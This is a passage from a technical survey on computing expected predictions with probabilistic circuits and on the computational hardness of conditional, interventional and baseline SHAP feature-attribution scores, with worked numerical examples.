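If we know only that a customer coughs, the numerator is 0.25 × 30 + 0.10 × 6 = 8.1 and the denominator is 0.35, so the expected prediction is 23.1. The usual shortcuts give different answers. Mean imputation replaces the unknown feature with its average. Half of all customers smoke, so it gives a cost of 18, halfway between 6 and 30. This is too low because 71% of people who cough are smokers. Filling in the most probable state treats the customer as a definite smoker and gives 30.

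### Decision trees

The insurer's model is a decision tree with four leaves, and for trees the numerator is easy to compute. In *Handling Missing Data in Decision Trees*, Khosravi, Vergari and colleagues (2020) run one marginal query per leaf to find the probability that the known values hold and the input reaches that leaf. They multiply each probability by the leaf's prediction, add up the results and divide by the probability of the known values. For the coughing customer, only two leaves have a non-zero probability, and they contribute 7.5 and 0.6.

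Any smooth, decomposable probabilistic circuit can supply these probabilities, whatever the shape of the tree. The method is exact for regression trees, for classification trees with probabilities at their leaves, and for forests that add or average such trees. It is not exact for a boosted classifier that sums log-odds and then applies a sigmoid, because applying the sigmoid to the average log-odds generally does not give the average predicted probability.

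### The recursion over pairs of nodes

A regression circuit can be much smaller than a tree because different branches can share parts. It is a smooth, decomposable and deterministic Boolean circuit with a number on each wire into an or-gate. An or-gate passes on the value of its one true input plus the number on that wire, and an and-gate adds the values of its two inputs. In the insurer's circuit, the wires into the top or-gate add 20 for smokers and 4 for non-smokers. Below these, coughing adds 10 for smokers and 2 for non-smokers.

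The probabilities in the table come from a mixture of two groups of equal size. In group A, 80% smoke and 60% cough. In group B, 20% smoke and 10% cough. Smoking and coughing are independent within each group but not in the whole population.

Khosravi, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions*, compute the numerator by working through pairs of nodes, with one node n from the probabilistic circuit and one node m from the regression circuit. Let P(n, m) be the probability under n that m is true. Let V(n, m) be the average value of m under n, counting m as zero wherever it is false. If n is a sum with weights θᵢ and m is an or-gate with wire numbers φⱼ, then

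V(n, m) = Σᵢ θᵢ Σⱼ [V(i, j) + φⱼ P(i, j)],

where i and j run over the inputs of n and m. If n is a product and m is an and-gate, each with a left and a right input, then

V(n, m) = P(left) V(right) + P(right) V(left),

where "left" stands for the pair of left inputs and "right" for the pair of right inputs. A similar recursion gives the probabilities P. At the bottom, the algorithm only has to check whether two single-variable conditions agree.

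To add the information that a customer coughs, we set the probability of not coughing to zero in both groups and leave the probability of coughing unchanged. For group A and the smoking branch, the smoking part has probability 0.8 and no value of its own, while the coughing part has probability 0.6 and value 10 × 0.6 = 6. The and-rule gives 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.8. The wire for smokers adds 20 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 9.6, making 14.4 in total. The other pairs work in the same way:

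| Pair | Nothing known | Known to cough |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, smokes | 20.80 | 14.40 |
| Group A, does not smoke | 1.04 | 0.72 |
| Group B, smokes | 4.20 | 0.60 |
| Group B, does not smoke | 3.36 | 0.48 |
| Sum, with each group weighted by ½ | 14.70 | 8.10 |
| Probability of what is known | 1 | 0.35 |
| Expected prediction | 14.7 | 23.1 |

The algorithm stores the result for each pair of nodes, so it never evaluates the same pair twice. Its running time is therefore at most proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes. This bound is loose, because the algorithm only pairs nodes that cover the same variables.

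### Why the circuits must split their variables alike

The and-rule multiplies a probability from one side by an average from the other. This is valid only if the left inputs of both nodes depend on the same variables, and the right inputs do too. Khosravi and colleagues ensure this by building both circuits on one vtree, a binary tree that has the variables at its leaves and determines how each and-gate and product node splits its variables. Circuits that share a vtree are compatible.

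Khosravi and colleagues prove that the task is #P-hard if the two circuits can have different vtrees. Their proof starts with a CNF formula and gives each variable a separate copy in every clause. A small probabilistic circuit, arranged variable by variable, spreads its probability evenly over the assignments in which all copies of each variable agree. A small regression circuit, arranged clause by clause, can output 1 exactly when every clause is true, because no two clauses share a copy. Each circuit is easy to use alone, but computing the expected output requires counting the formula's solutions, because it equals the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of original variables. For example, (A ∨ B) ∧ (¬A ∨ B) is true in two of the four cases, so the expected output is ½.

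Some incompatible circuits can still be rebuilt to match. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) gives a general algorithm for converting a circuit that follows one vtree into an equivalent circuit that follows another. For contiguous structures, a class defined in the paper, the complexity of the conversion is polynomial or only slightly worse.

### Averages, variances and higher moments

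The same recursion can compute the average of the prediction raised to any power k, in time proportional to k² times the product of the circuit sizes. The averages for k = 1 and k = 2 give the variance. For the coughing customer, the standard deviation is about 10.8, because the cost could be either 30 or 6.

Khosravi and colleagues applied this to a model trained on data about yearly health insurance costs in the United States. The expected prediction was $31,355 for smokers and $8,741 for non-smokers, while the expected predictions for women and men differed by only $974. For female smokers with one child, the average prediction was $30,974 in the southeast, with a standard deviation of $11,229, and $27,250 in the southwest, with a standard deviation of $7,717. The dataset contained only four such people in the southeast and three in the southwest, so averaging over their records would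 have been unreliable. But the circuit's estimates for such small groups depend heavily on patterns learned from everyone else in the data.

### What changes when the output is a probability

Adding a sigmoid to a regression circuit turns it into a classifier called a logistic circuit. Computing the expected prediction of a logistic circuit is NP-hard, even if it has the same vtree as the probabilistic circuit over the features. This follows from an earlier theorem by Khosravi and colleagues that averaging a logistic regression over a naive Bayes distribution is NP-hard.

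Their proof starts from the known NP-hard problem of deciding whether a naive Bayes classifier's output exceeds a threshold T with probability greater than a given number. It shifts the classifier's log-odds so that T corresponds to zero, then multiplies them by a very large constant, which again makes the sigmoid nearly a step from 0 to 1. The average output is then the probability that the original output exceeds T. The #P-hardness result of Van den Broeck and colleagues for independent features came later and is stronger.

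The moments of the log-odds still allow an approximation. Khosravi and colleagues expand the sigmoid as a Taylor series around a point close to the average log-odds, then replace each power in the series with its exact moment. If the series is centred exactly on the average, the first-order approximation is the sigmoid of the average log-odds. Suppose the log-odds are 1 or 5 with equal probability. The true expected prediction is 0.862, but the first-order approximation gives 0.953. Adding the variance term lowers this to 0.871. More terms don't always help, because the series diverges for log-odds too far from its centre.

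Another solution is to choose a distribution that matches the classifier. If a joint distribution over features and class gives the same class probabilities as the classifier on every complete input, then the expected prediction is the probability of the class given the known features. A naive Bayes model can compute this probability in linear time. Every logistic regression has infinitely many naive Bayes models that agree with it, and Khosravi and colleagues select the one that best fits the observed features, a method they call naive conformant learning. This doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, which covers arbitrary pairings of a logistic regression with a naive Bayes model.

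The expected prediction depends on which of these naive Bayes models we choose. Khosravi and colleagues give two that match the same classifier, whose log-odds are −1.16 + 2.23x₁ − 0.20x₂. If we know only that X₂ = 1, the expected prediction is 0.474 under one and 0.355 under the other.

### Which operations keep a circuit tractable

Computing an expected prediction means multiplying two circuits and summing out the unknown variables. Vergari and colleagues break many other queries into similar steps and work out when each step produces a circuit that is still easy to sum. Regression circuits first need a polynomial-time translation, because their and-gates add instead of multiplying. The table assumes that all circuits are smooth and decomposable.

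| Operation | Condition that makes it easy | Bound on cost | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum p + q | None | Sum of the sizes | – |
| Product p × q | Compatible | Product of the sizes | #P-hard |
| Whole-number power pⁿ | Compatible with itself | Size to the power n | #P-hard |
| Other real powers, such as 1/p | Deterministic | Size of p | #P-hard |
| Quotient p / q | Compatible, with q deterministic | Product of the sizes | #P-hard |
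| Logarithm log p | Deterministic | Size of p | #P-hard |
| Exponential eᵖ | p is a weighted sum of single variables | Size of p | #P-hard |

Real powers, quotients and logarithms are taken only where they are defined, which excludes states with probability zero. In a deterministic circuit, at most one term of each sum is non-zero, so the power of a sum is the sum of the powers, and the new circuit can keep the structure of the old one.

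The table also shows why logistic regression is difficult. The sigmoid is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Because t is a weighted sum of features, e⁻ᵗ is a product of one-variable functions, and adding 1 to it is easy. But both terms of 1 + e⁻ᵗ are positive for every input, so the sum isn't deterministic and there is no general way to take its reciprocal efficiently. Vergari and colleagues show that the only continuous functions that decompose over sums or products are linear functions, powers, logarithms and exponentials, which excludes the sigmoid.

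In their experiments, multiplying two deterministic circuits produced a circuit only slightly bigger than the larger input, far below the theoretical bound. The largest intermediate circuit, used to compare two distributions over DNA data, had more than 3 million edges, and the whole computation took about a minute.

*A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2024) extends the scheme to circuits where "plus" and "times" can mean other operations, such as "or" and "and", or maximum and multiplication. Its three basic steps are combining the values of a variable, multiplying circuits and applying a function to a circuit's output. Summing out a variable and maximising over it are both versions of the first step. The paper also gives general conditions for translating safely between kinds of circuit. The need for determinism when "or" becomes "plus" is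 a special case of these conditions.

### Experiments with missing features

In 2019, Khosravi and colleagues tested naive conformant learning on five datasets, removing features completely at random. The table shows results for the three non-image datasets, which cover forest types (Covtype), incomes (Adult) and DNA sequences (Splice). A higher F1 score means more accurate classification, and a lower cross entropy means the predictions are closer to those the original classifier makes with all features known. Each comparison is with the best of four simple rules, which replace a missing feature with its minimum, maximum, mean or median.

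| Dataset | Features missing | F1, conformant learning | F1, best simple rule | Cross entropy, conformant learning | Cross entropy, best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covtype | 40% | 61.7 | 58.1 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| Covtype | 80% | 51.7 | 46.3 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| Adult | 40% | 81.2 | 79.8 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| Adult | 80% | 73.5 | 76.0 | 46.6 | 52.6 |
| Splice | 40% | 87.2 | 82.3 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
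| Splice | 80% | 59.1 | 45.7 | 94.0 | 92.0 |

The expected prediction usually did better than the simple rules, but the result sometimes depended on whether the measure was cross entropy with the original classifier or accuracy. With 80% of features missing, the expected prediction had lower cross entropy than the best simple rule on Adult but was less accurate, and the reverse was true on Splice. Cross entropy is more relevant for attribution, because the aim is to explain the model even when its predictions are wrong.

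Khosravi and colleagues tested the pairwise algorithm the same year on four regression datasets and two image datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They compared it with mean and median imputation, the most probable state, and MICE, which repeatedly predicts each missing feature from the others. It had lower errors than all of them on the regression datasets. On the image datasets, the first-order sigmoid approximation was also more accurate than the alternatives. The speed advantage was greatest on Elevators, an aircraft-control dataset with 182 binary features, where one round of predictions took 31 seconds, compared with 364 for MICE and 994 for random sampling from the circuit. Learning the circuit had first taken 2,105 seconds. On the small insurance dataset, MICE was slightly faster, at 11 seconds against 13.

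In 2020, Khosravi and colleagues tested the tree method on the same insurance data with models trained by XGBoost, a program for building tree ensembles. When features were missing only at prediction time, expected predictions had lower errors than median imputation and XGBoost's own handling of missing values. XGBoost always sent missing values down the first branch because its training data had none. When the training data also had missing values, expected predictions and XGBoost's own handling performed about equally well with up to 40% of features missing.

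All these tests removed features at random, but in practice a missing value can be informative, as when a doctor orders a test only for patients who seem ill. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) reports that filling in even a fixed value can lead to optimal predictions under any pattern of missingness if a sufficiently flexible model is then trained on the filled-in data. *Integrated Imputation-Classification for Supervised Learning with Missing Data* (2026) trains the imputation and the classifier together for similar reasons. Both approaches are good options when only accurate predictions matter, but they produce a new model. Attribution has to explain the model already in use, so it still requires that model's expected output.

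Other recent work combines exact averaging with neural networks. In *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits*, Braun, Sidheekh and Vergari (2025) use a probabilistic circuit to compress incomplete data and a neural network to reconstruct it. They report that this handles missing data more robustly than fully neural versions. One baseline in *NANO* (2026) is a 2018 method that models the missing inputs with a mixture of Gaussians and computes the exact average output of a network's first layer. The later layers are non-linear too, so feeding them this average does not generally give the network's exact expected prediction.

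## Why conditional scores stay hard when marginals are easy

A conditional SHAP score combines the expected predictions of exponentially many coalitions. When features are independent, we can compute the score without listing the coalitions. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no such shortcut exists for naive Bayes, one of the simplest models of dependent features. In this model, a class variable X₀ influences features X₁ to Xₙ, which are independent of each other once the class is known. Even when the predictor takes X₀ as one of its inputs and returns it unchanged, deciding whether the SHAP score of X₀ exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard.

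Suppose X₀ records whether a patient has flu. Half of all patients have it, and fever and cough each occur in 60% of patients with flu and 20% of the others. Each symptom is therefore three times as common with flu as without, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. We want to explain the output for a patient who has flu and both symptoms.

If a coalition doesn't include X₀, its value is the probability of flu given the known symptoms. The odds of flu start at 1 to 1, and each known symptom multiplies them by 3. If the coalition includes X₀, its value is 1.

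| Known before X₀ joins | Probability of flu | Gain from X₀ | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Fever | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Cough | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Both | 9/10 | 1/10 | 1/3 |

The score of X₀ is 1/6 + 1/24 + 1/24 + 1/30 = 17/60. All three scores must add up to 1 − 1/2 = 30/60, which leaves 13/60 for the two symptoms. Each symptom therefore has a score of 13/120, although the predictor uses neither.

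### How the score encodes number partitioning

With n symptoms, let wᵢ be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of symptom i and w₀ the logarithm of the prior odds. Logarithms turn the multiplication of odds into addition, so the value of a coalition S of symptoms is

v(S) = σ(w₀ + Σ wᵢ),

where the sum runs over the members of S and σ is the logistic function. The score of X₀ is therefore

φ₀ = 1 − Σ |S|! (n − |S|)! / (n + 1)! × σ(w₀ + Σ wᵢ),

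where the outer sum runs over all 2ⁿ coalitions of symptoms. The Shapley weights add up to 1, so this is 1 minus the average of a logistic function over a random coalition. A similar average made logistic regression hard to explain under independence. There the logistic function was part of the model, but here it comes from Bayes' rule, so a simpler model does not remove it.

Van den Broeck and colleagues use this average to solve number partitioning, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. Let the numbers be k₁ to kₙ, with total 2c. They give symptom i a likelihood ratio of e^(m·kᵢ), for some large m, and set the prior odds to e^(−m(c + ½)). If a coalition's numbers add up to s, its log-odds are m(s − c − ½). The probability of flu is therefore almost 1 if s is greater than c, and almost 0 otherwise.

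Each coalition has the same Shapley weight as its complement. If their totals differ, one coalition's probability is almost 1 and the other's is almost 0. If their totals are equal, both probabilities are almost 0. The score is therefore almost exactly ½ if no equal split exists, and higher if one does. The numbers 1, 2 and 5 have no equal split, so their score is almost exactly ½. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 can be split into {1, 2} and {3}, which each have weight 1/12, so their score rises to about 7/12.

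The increase can be extremely small. If forty numbers have only one equal split, into two groups of twenty, the score exceeds ½ by about 2 × 10⁻¹³. The proof is therefore about scores computed to many digits.

The proof also needs extreme parameters. Number partitioning is hard only when the numbers have many digits, and for such numbers e^(m·kᵢ) would take exponentially many digits to write out, so the proof implicitly assumes that the model stores logarithms of probabilities. If all the wᵢ are small whole multiples of a common unit, we can compute the score of X₀ by tabulating totals as for logistic regression, with a separate tally for each coalition size.

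### Why determinism and decomposability are not enough

The flu model is a small probabilistic circuit:

0.5 x₀ (0.6x₁ + 0.4x̄₁)(0.6x₂ + 0.4x̄₂) + 0.5 x̄₀ (0.2x₁ + 0.8x̄₁)(0.2x₂ + 0.8x̄₂)

The circuit for the data distribution is smooth, decomposable and deterministic. It is deterministic because x₀ and x̄₀ cannot both be 1 on a complete input. Marginals, most probable states and the expected prediction for any one coalition are therefore easy to compute. Arenas and colleagues showed that the scores of a deterministic, decomposable classifier are also easy to compute when the features are independent. When the features are dependent, the scores can remain hard to compute even if the data distribution is also deterministic and decomposable.

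The difficulty comes from the division in each conditional probability:

| Known symptoms | Probability of flu and these symptoms | Probability of these symptoms | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| One | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3/4 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.2 | 9/10 |

We can add up the numerators without listing the coalitions. Their total is 0.5 × (1 + 0.6)² = 1.28, and with n symptoms the exponent would be n. The polynomial method also relies on each denominator being a product with one factor per known symptom, which would be true if the symptoms were independent. They are dependent here, since the probability of having both is 0.2 and independence would make it 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The denominator for k known symptoms is 0.5 × 0.6ᵏ + 0.5 × 0.2ᵏ, and the reciprocal of this sum does not split into one factor per symptom.

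Determinism normally makes reciprocals easy to compute, but only on complete inputs. When a coalition leaves the class unknown, both halves of the circuit are positive, so the probability of the known symptoms is no longer a deterministic sum as a function of the coalition.

The theorem extends to every class of distributions that can represent naive Bayes models. Van den Broeck and colleagues list Bayesian networks (including those with a nearly tree-like structure), Markov networks, factor graphs and decomposable probabilistic circuits as examples. The theorem also covers every class of predictors that includes a function of X₀ alone, such as linear regression and decision trees.

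To address the possible objection that real predictors do not receive the class as an input, the paper adds a chain of exact copies of X₀ to the network, hides all but the last copy, and has the predictor return that one. The predictor then returns an ordinary observed variable at the edge of the network, and the scores stay the same.

### Hardness on a plain table of data

Many users have no model of the data distribution, so they use the empirical distribution, which gives each of the dataset's m records probability 1/m. Computing any coalition's value then takes one pass over the data, averaging the model's predictions for the records that agree with the explained input on the known features. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing SHAP scores under empirical distributions is still #P-hard, even if the predictor returns the value of a single feature.

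Here is an example with three records. The predictor returns X₀, and we want to explain record 1.

| Record | X₀ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A coalition of known features from A, B and C has value 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of records that agree with record 1 on those features, because X₀ is 1 only in record 1. Of the eight coalitions, two have ℓ = 1, four have ℓ = 2 and two have ℓ = 3. The Shapley-weighted average of 1/ℓ is 11/18, so the score of X₀ is 1 − 11/18 = 7/18.

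The same counts determine how many solutions a certain logical formula has. Give each record a variable U and each of the columns A, B and C a variable V, and write one clause for every 0 in those columns:

(U₂ ∨ V_C) ∧ (U₃ ∨ V_A)

Each assignment selects the records and columns whose variables are 0. The formula is true exactly when every selected record has a 1 in every selected column. If ℓ records have a 1 in every column of a set, that set can therefore be combined with any of the 2^ℓ subsets of those records. Here, two column sets have one such record, four have two, and two have three, so the formula has 2 × 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 8 = 36 solutions.

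The score depends on the values 1/ℓ and the number of solutions depends on the values 2^ℓ, so the proof has to recover the counts from the scores. Adding a record that agrees with record 1 on A, B and C but has X₀ = 0 changes every 1/ℓ to 1/(ℓ + 1). Adding more such records gives more equations in the same unknown counts, and adding columns separates the coalitions by size. Solving these equations gives the counts and hence the number of solutions, which Provan and Ball proved in 1983 is #P-hard to compute for formulas of this type.

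This proof, unlike the naive Bayes one, uses no extreme probabilities. It also gives a second, stronger hardness result for circuits. After merging duplicate records, we can write a dataset as a sum with one product per distinct record. This sum is a smooth, decomposable and deterministic circuit of about the same size as the dataset.

### What this means for TreeSHAP

Lundberg and colleagues originally presented TreeSHAP, an algorithm for decision trees, as exact and fast for conditional scores. To value a coalition, it walks down the tree. If a node tests a known feature, it follows the matching branch. Otherwise, it averages both branches, weighted by the number of training records that went each way.

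Van den Broeck and colleagues show TreeSHAP's error with six records: two with (X₁, X₂) = (0, 0), one with (0, 1), one with (1, 0) and two with (1, 1). The tree tests X₁ first and then X₂. Two of the three records with X₂ = 0 have X₁ = 0, so the correct value when only X₂ = 0 is known is ⅔ F(0, 0) + ⅓ F(1, 0), where F is the tree's prediction. TreeSHAP gives both predictions a weight of ½, because three of the six records went each way at the top of the tree. These weights don't account for X₂ = 0 making X₁ = 0 more likely.

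If we know only that X₁ = 0, the same procedure gives ⅔ F(0, 0) + ⅓ F(0, 1), which is correct. In this example, it returns the conditional value for one feature and the interventional value for the other, and the order in which the tree tests the features determines which feature gets which value.

The algorithm cannot be corrected to compute conditional scores exactly in polynomial time unless #P-hard problems have polynomial-time algorithms. It was meant to compute scores under a distribution defined by a tree. Any empirical distribution can be written as a binary tree at most twice the size of its table, so the hardness result for datasets also applies to distributions defined by trees. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that TreeSHAP now offers both this "path-dependent" method and an interventional one, which is the default in recent releases.

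### An exception for features in a chain

Conditional scores are easy to compute for some dependent features. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) considers Markovian distributions, in which features have a fixed order and each depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor.

To compare this with the flu example, let X₀ be a fair coin, let X₁ equal X₀ with probability ¾, and let X₂ equal X₁ with probability ¾. The predictor again returns X₀, and all three variables are 1.

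| Known before X₀ joins | Value under naive Bayes | Value in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X₁ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| X₂ | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| Both | 9/10 | 3/4 |
| Score of X₀ | 17/60 | 17/48 |

In the chain, X₂ gives no further information about X₀ once X₁ is known. For this predictor, only the known variable nearest X₀ matters, so conditioning on subsets of the n other variables gives at most n + 1 different values instead of 2ⁿ.

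The general algorithm relies on the fact that the denominators now split into factors. Take a sequence of five symbols of which the first, third and fifth are known to be a, a and b. The probability of these values is

P(w₁ = a) × P(w₃ = a | w₁ = a) × P(w₅ = b | w₃ = a).

Its reciprocal is the product of the three reciprocals. Each factor depends only on the current position, the last known position and the symbol there. A procedure that reads a coalition from left to right can therefore store only these three values instead of the whole history. For fifty yes/no features, there are about 7,800 possible states.

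Marzouk and de la Higuera apply this to weighted automata, which process a sequence by multiplying a starting vector by one matrix per symbol and then by a final vector. Their algorithm builds separate automata for the reciprocals, the data distribution and the coalitions of each size. It then multiplies them with the model and sums over all sequences and coalitions. The running time is polynomial in the model size, the number of possible symbols and the sequence length.

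The result also covers yes/no decision trees. Each path to a "yes" leaf fixes some features and leaves the others free, so a small automaton can recognise the inputs that follow that path. No input follows two paths, so adding these automata gives an automaton for the whole tree.

The proof assumes that all transition probabilities are positive. It also works for chains in which each feature depends on a few predecessors, but the paper leaves deterministic, decomposable circuits under Markovian distributions as an open problem. The method would suit text or measurements over time better than a table of ages, incomes and postcodes, whose columns have no natural order.

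Hidden variables remove the advantage. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state evolves as a chain and each observed feature depends on the current state. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) lists conditional scores under these distributions as #P-hard, even for decision trees and linear regression. If the hidden state never changes, the observed features follow a naive Bayes model with an unobserved class. Knowing one feature then no longer makes the earlier ones irrelevant to the later ones, so the factorisation fails.

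Other recent results on tractable models still assume that features are independent. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that SHAP scores are easy to compute for regression models that add up separate functions of each feature. The score of feature i is its function's value at the observed input minus that function's average. But the model that returns X₀ is also additive, so the naive Bayes theorem rules out a general extension to dependent features. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) defines its scores with conditional expectations but also assumes independent features, which it describes as a common convention. Even with independent features, SHAP scores can be hard to compute. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves #P-hardness for binarized neural networks with a single hidden layer when all inputs are equally likely.

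### Exact coalition values with sampled orders

When the exact score is too hard to compute, we can still use a circuit to estimate it. As under independence, we sample orders in which the features join the coalition. For each order, the circuit computes the coalition's exact value before and after the feature being scored joins, and we average the differences. This works whenever the expected prediction is easy to compute.

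If predictions lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives, for N independent orders,

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 e^(−Nε²/2).

The bound again requires about 74,000 orders to guarantee an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, because it uses only the range of the differences. But exact coalition values remove one source of randomness, so the actual error is often smaller.

In the flu example, the gain from X₀ is ½, ¼ or 1/10, each with probability ⅓. Under the usual normal approximation, about 1,000 orders would achieve the same precision. If we instead estimated each coalition's value from one random patient who matched the known features, we would need about 7,800 orders.

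Each order provides a difference for every feature, so we can estimate all the scores from the same orders. For a hundred features, about 166,000 orders are enough to guarantee with 95% confidence that every score has an error below 0.01. Each order requires 99 new coalition values, so the full estimate takes roughly 16 million expected predictions. The differences within each order add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so the estimated scores add up to exactly that amount too.

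Without a tractable distribution, the coalition values also contain errors. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that conditional scores require estimates of conditional distributions for arbitrary coalitions. It studies the related problem of measuring a feature's importance across a whole population, and reports that two existing software packages provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees for their conditional estimates.

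Hoeffding's guarantee is additive, so the error is at most 0.01 whether the true score is 0.5 or 0.0001. The sign of a small score may therefore remain unknown. Each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many orders. Detecting the equal split of forty numbers described above would require an error of about 10⁻¹³, or more than 10²⁶ orders by the same bound.

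## Interventional and baseline scores under hidden Markov models and tensor trains

Conditional scores are hard because each coalition's value has its own denominator, the probability of the known features. The interventional rule has no such denominator. It draws a complete record y from the data and overwrites the features in S with their observed values:

v(S) = Σ p(y) f(x_S, y_R),

where the sum runs over all records y. Every coalition uses the same probabilities p(y), so we can add up the values of many coalitions in one pass, even when the features depend on each other.

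### A fever alarm over three days

Suppose a patient either has flu or doesn't on each of three days. The chance of flu on day 1 is ½, and each later day repeats the previous day's state with probability ¾. Fever occurs on 60% of flu days and 20% of other days. We observe only the fevers, so this is a hidden Markov model. An alarm returns 1 if the patient has a fever on all three days, and we want to explain why it returned 1.

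We keep one polynomial in z for each hidden state. Its zᵏ coefficient sums over all coalitions of k of the days so far. For each day, we multiply the flu polynomial by 0.6 + z and the no-flu polynomial by 0.2 + z. The constants 0.6 and 0.2 are the probabilities of drawing a fever on an absent day with and without flu, and z marks a known day, on which the draw doesn't matter. Between days, we mix the two polynomials with weights ¾ and ¼.

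| After day | Flu | No flu |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 + 0.5z | 0.1 + 0.5z |
| 2 | 0.15 + 0.55z + 0.5z² | 0.03 + 0.25z + 0.5z² |
| 3 | 0.072 + 0.405z + 0.775z² + 0.5z³ | 0.012 + 0.125z + 0.425z² + 0.5z³ |

The last row adds up to 0.084 + 0.53z + 1.2z² + z³. The average prediction is therefore 0.084, the values of the three single-day coalitions total 0.53, and those of the three two-day coalitions total 1.2.

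To score day 2, we run the calculation once with day 2 always known and once with it always absent. The coefficients are 0.17, 0.8 and 1 in the first run and 0.084, 0.36 and 0.4 in the second. Multiplying their differences by the Shapley weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 and adding the results gives a score of 0.302. Days 1 and 3 each get 0.307, and the three scores add up to 1 − 0.084. With n days, each polynomial has at most n + 1 coefficients, so the work for one score grows with n² instead of 2ⁿ.

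Under the conditional rule, a known fever is also evidence of flu. We would have to multiply by 0.6z or 0.2z instead of z, and then divide each coalition's total by the probability of its known fevers. That probability is 0.18 for days 1 and 2 but 0.17 for days 1 and 3, so we could no longer merge coalitions of the same size.

Linear regression shows the same contrast. Under the interventional rule, a feature adds its weight times the difference between its observed value and its mean, whichever coalition it joins, so the closed formula for independent features holds for every distribution. Under the conditional rule, scores can be hard to compute even for a linear model that returns one feature unchanged.

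### The automaton construction

Marzouk and colleagues prove that interventional and baseline scores are easy to compute for every weighted automaton if the data follow a hidden Markov model. The automaton and the hidden Markov model both multiply one matrix per symbol. In the hidden Markov model, each symbol's matrix combines the transition probabilities with the probability of that symbol in each hidden state.

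The proof uses three parallel sequences. The coalition sequence has the observed symbol where a feature is known and a placeholder where it is absent. The drawn sequence is sampled from the data distribution, and the mixed sequence is the model's input. A checking automaton outputs 1 if the mixed sequence has the observed symbol at every known position and the drawn symbol at every other position. Otherwise it outputs 0. The automaton only has to track its position, so it needs n + 1 states.

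The score of feature i then takes three steps:

1. Multiply the checking automaton by the model and sum over all mixed sequences. This gives the prediction for each coalition and each draw. Do the same with feature i forced to be known, and subtract to get the gain from i.
2. Multiply by the hidden Markov model and sum over all drawn sequences, which gives the expected gain for each coalition.
3. Multiply by an automaton that outputs the Shapley weight of each coalition without i, and sum over all coalition sequences.

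The weight automaton counts placeholders. It combines n smaller automata, one for each possible count, and has about n³ states in total.

Each sum has exponentially many terms, but a matrix identity lets us compute it without enumerating them. The Kronecker product A ⊗ B replaces each entry of A with that entry times B. Since (AB) ⊗ (CD) = (A ⊗ C)(B ⊗ D), the product of two automata's outputs is the output of a single automaton with larger matrices. We can then sum over all sequences by adding the matrices for the different symbols at each position and multiplying the results. For fifty yes/no features, we multiply fifty matrices instead of summing over 2⁵⁰ sequences.

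Baseline scores use the same construction, with a hidden Markov model that always generates the reference input.

Hidden Markov models can represent naive Bayes models and also any dataset, using the beginnings of its records as hidden states. For instance, the TreeSHAP example has six records: two (0, 0), one (0, 1), one (1, 0) and two (1, 1). The model for these records starts in state "0" with probability ½ and moves from there to "00" with probability ⅔. Interventional scores are therefore easy to compute on both kinds of distribution for which Van den Broeck and colleagues proved conditional scores hard to compute.

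For a dataset, the interventional value is the average of the baseline values with each record as the reference, so by linearity the interventional score is the average of the baseline scores. Hidden Markov models are more general than datasets because they can spread probability over exponentially many inputs.

The result also covers linear regression, decision trees, and ensembles that add or average the outputs of their trees, because these convert to weighted automata in polynomial time. The model and the distribution can use any fixed feature order, as long as it is the same for both.

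Marzouk and colleagues report no timings and did not try to optimise their algorithm. Multiplying the bounds they list gives a running time proportional to n⁹ for a single score. The polynomial method from the fever example is much faster, taking about n²(ab)² steps per feature if the model has a states and the distribution has b.

They also consider global scores, which they define as a feature's average score over all inputs. Positive and negative scores can cancel in this average, and under both the conditional and interventional rules they cancel completely, so every feature has a global score of zero. Under the conditional rule, this happens because every coalition's value averages out to the mean prediction. Under the interventional rule, the explained input and the drawn record are, in this average, independent draws from the same distribution. Swapping them shows that a coalition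 has the same average value as the set of all features outside it, so each average gain from a feature is offset by an equal loss in another coalition with the same Shapley weight. A useful measure of overall importance would have to average something else, such as the absolute scores.

### Tensor trains and parallel computation

A tensor is a table with any number of indices. A model of n yes/no features is a tensor with 2ⁿ entries, one for each input. A tensor train stores such a table as a chain of small three-index arrays called cores. Choosing a value for a feature turns its core into a matrix, and multiplying the matrices gives the entry. A tensor train therefore works like a weighted automaton with different matrices at each position. The rank is the number of rows or columns in these matrices.

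*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* writes the Shapley formula as a product of two tensors, summed over all coalitions. The coalition-weight tensor contains a signed weight for each feature i and coalition S:

(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! if S contains i,
−|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! if it does not.

(The paper prints |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! for both cases, apart from the sign, but this is undefined when S contains every feature. The correction only requires leaving i out of the count.)

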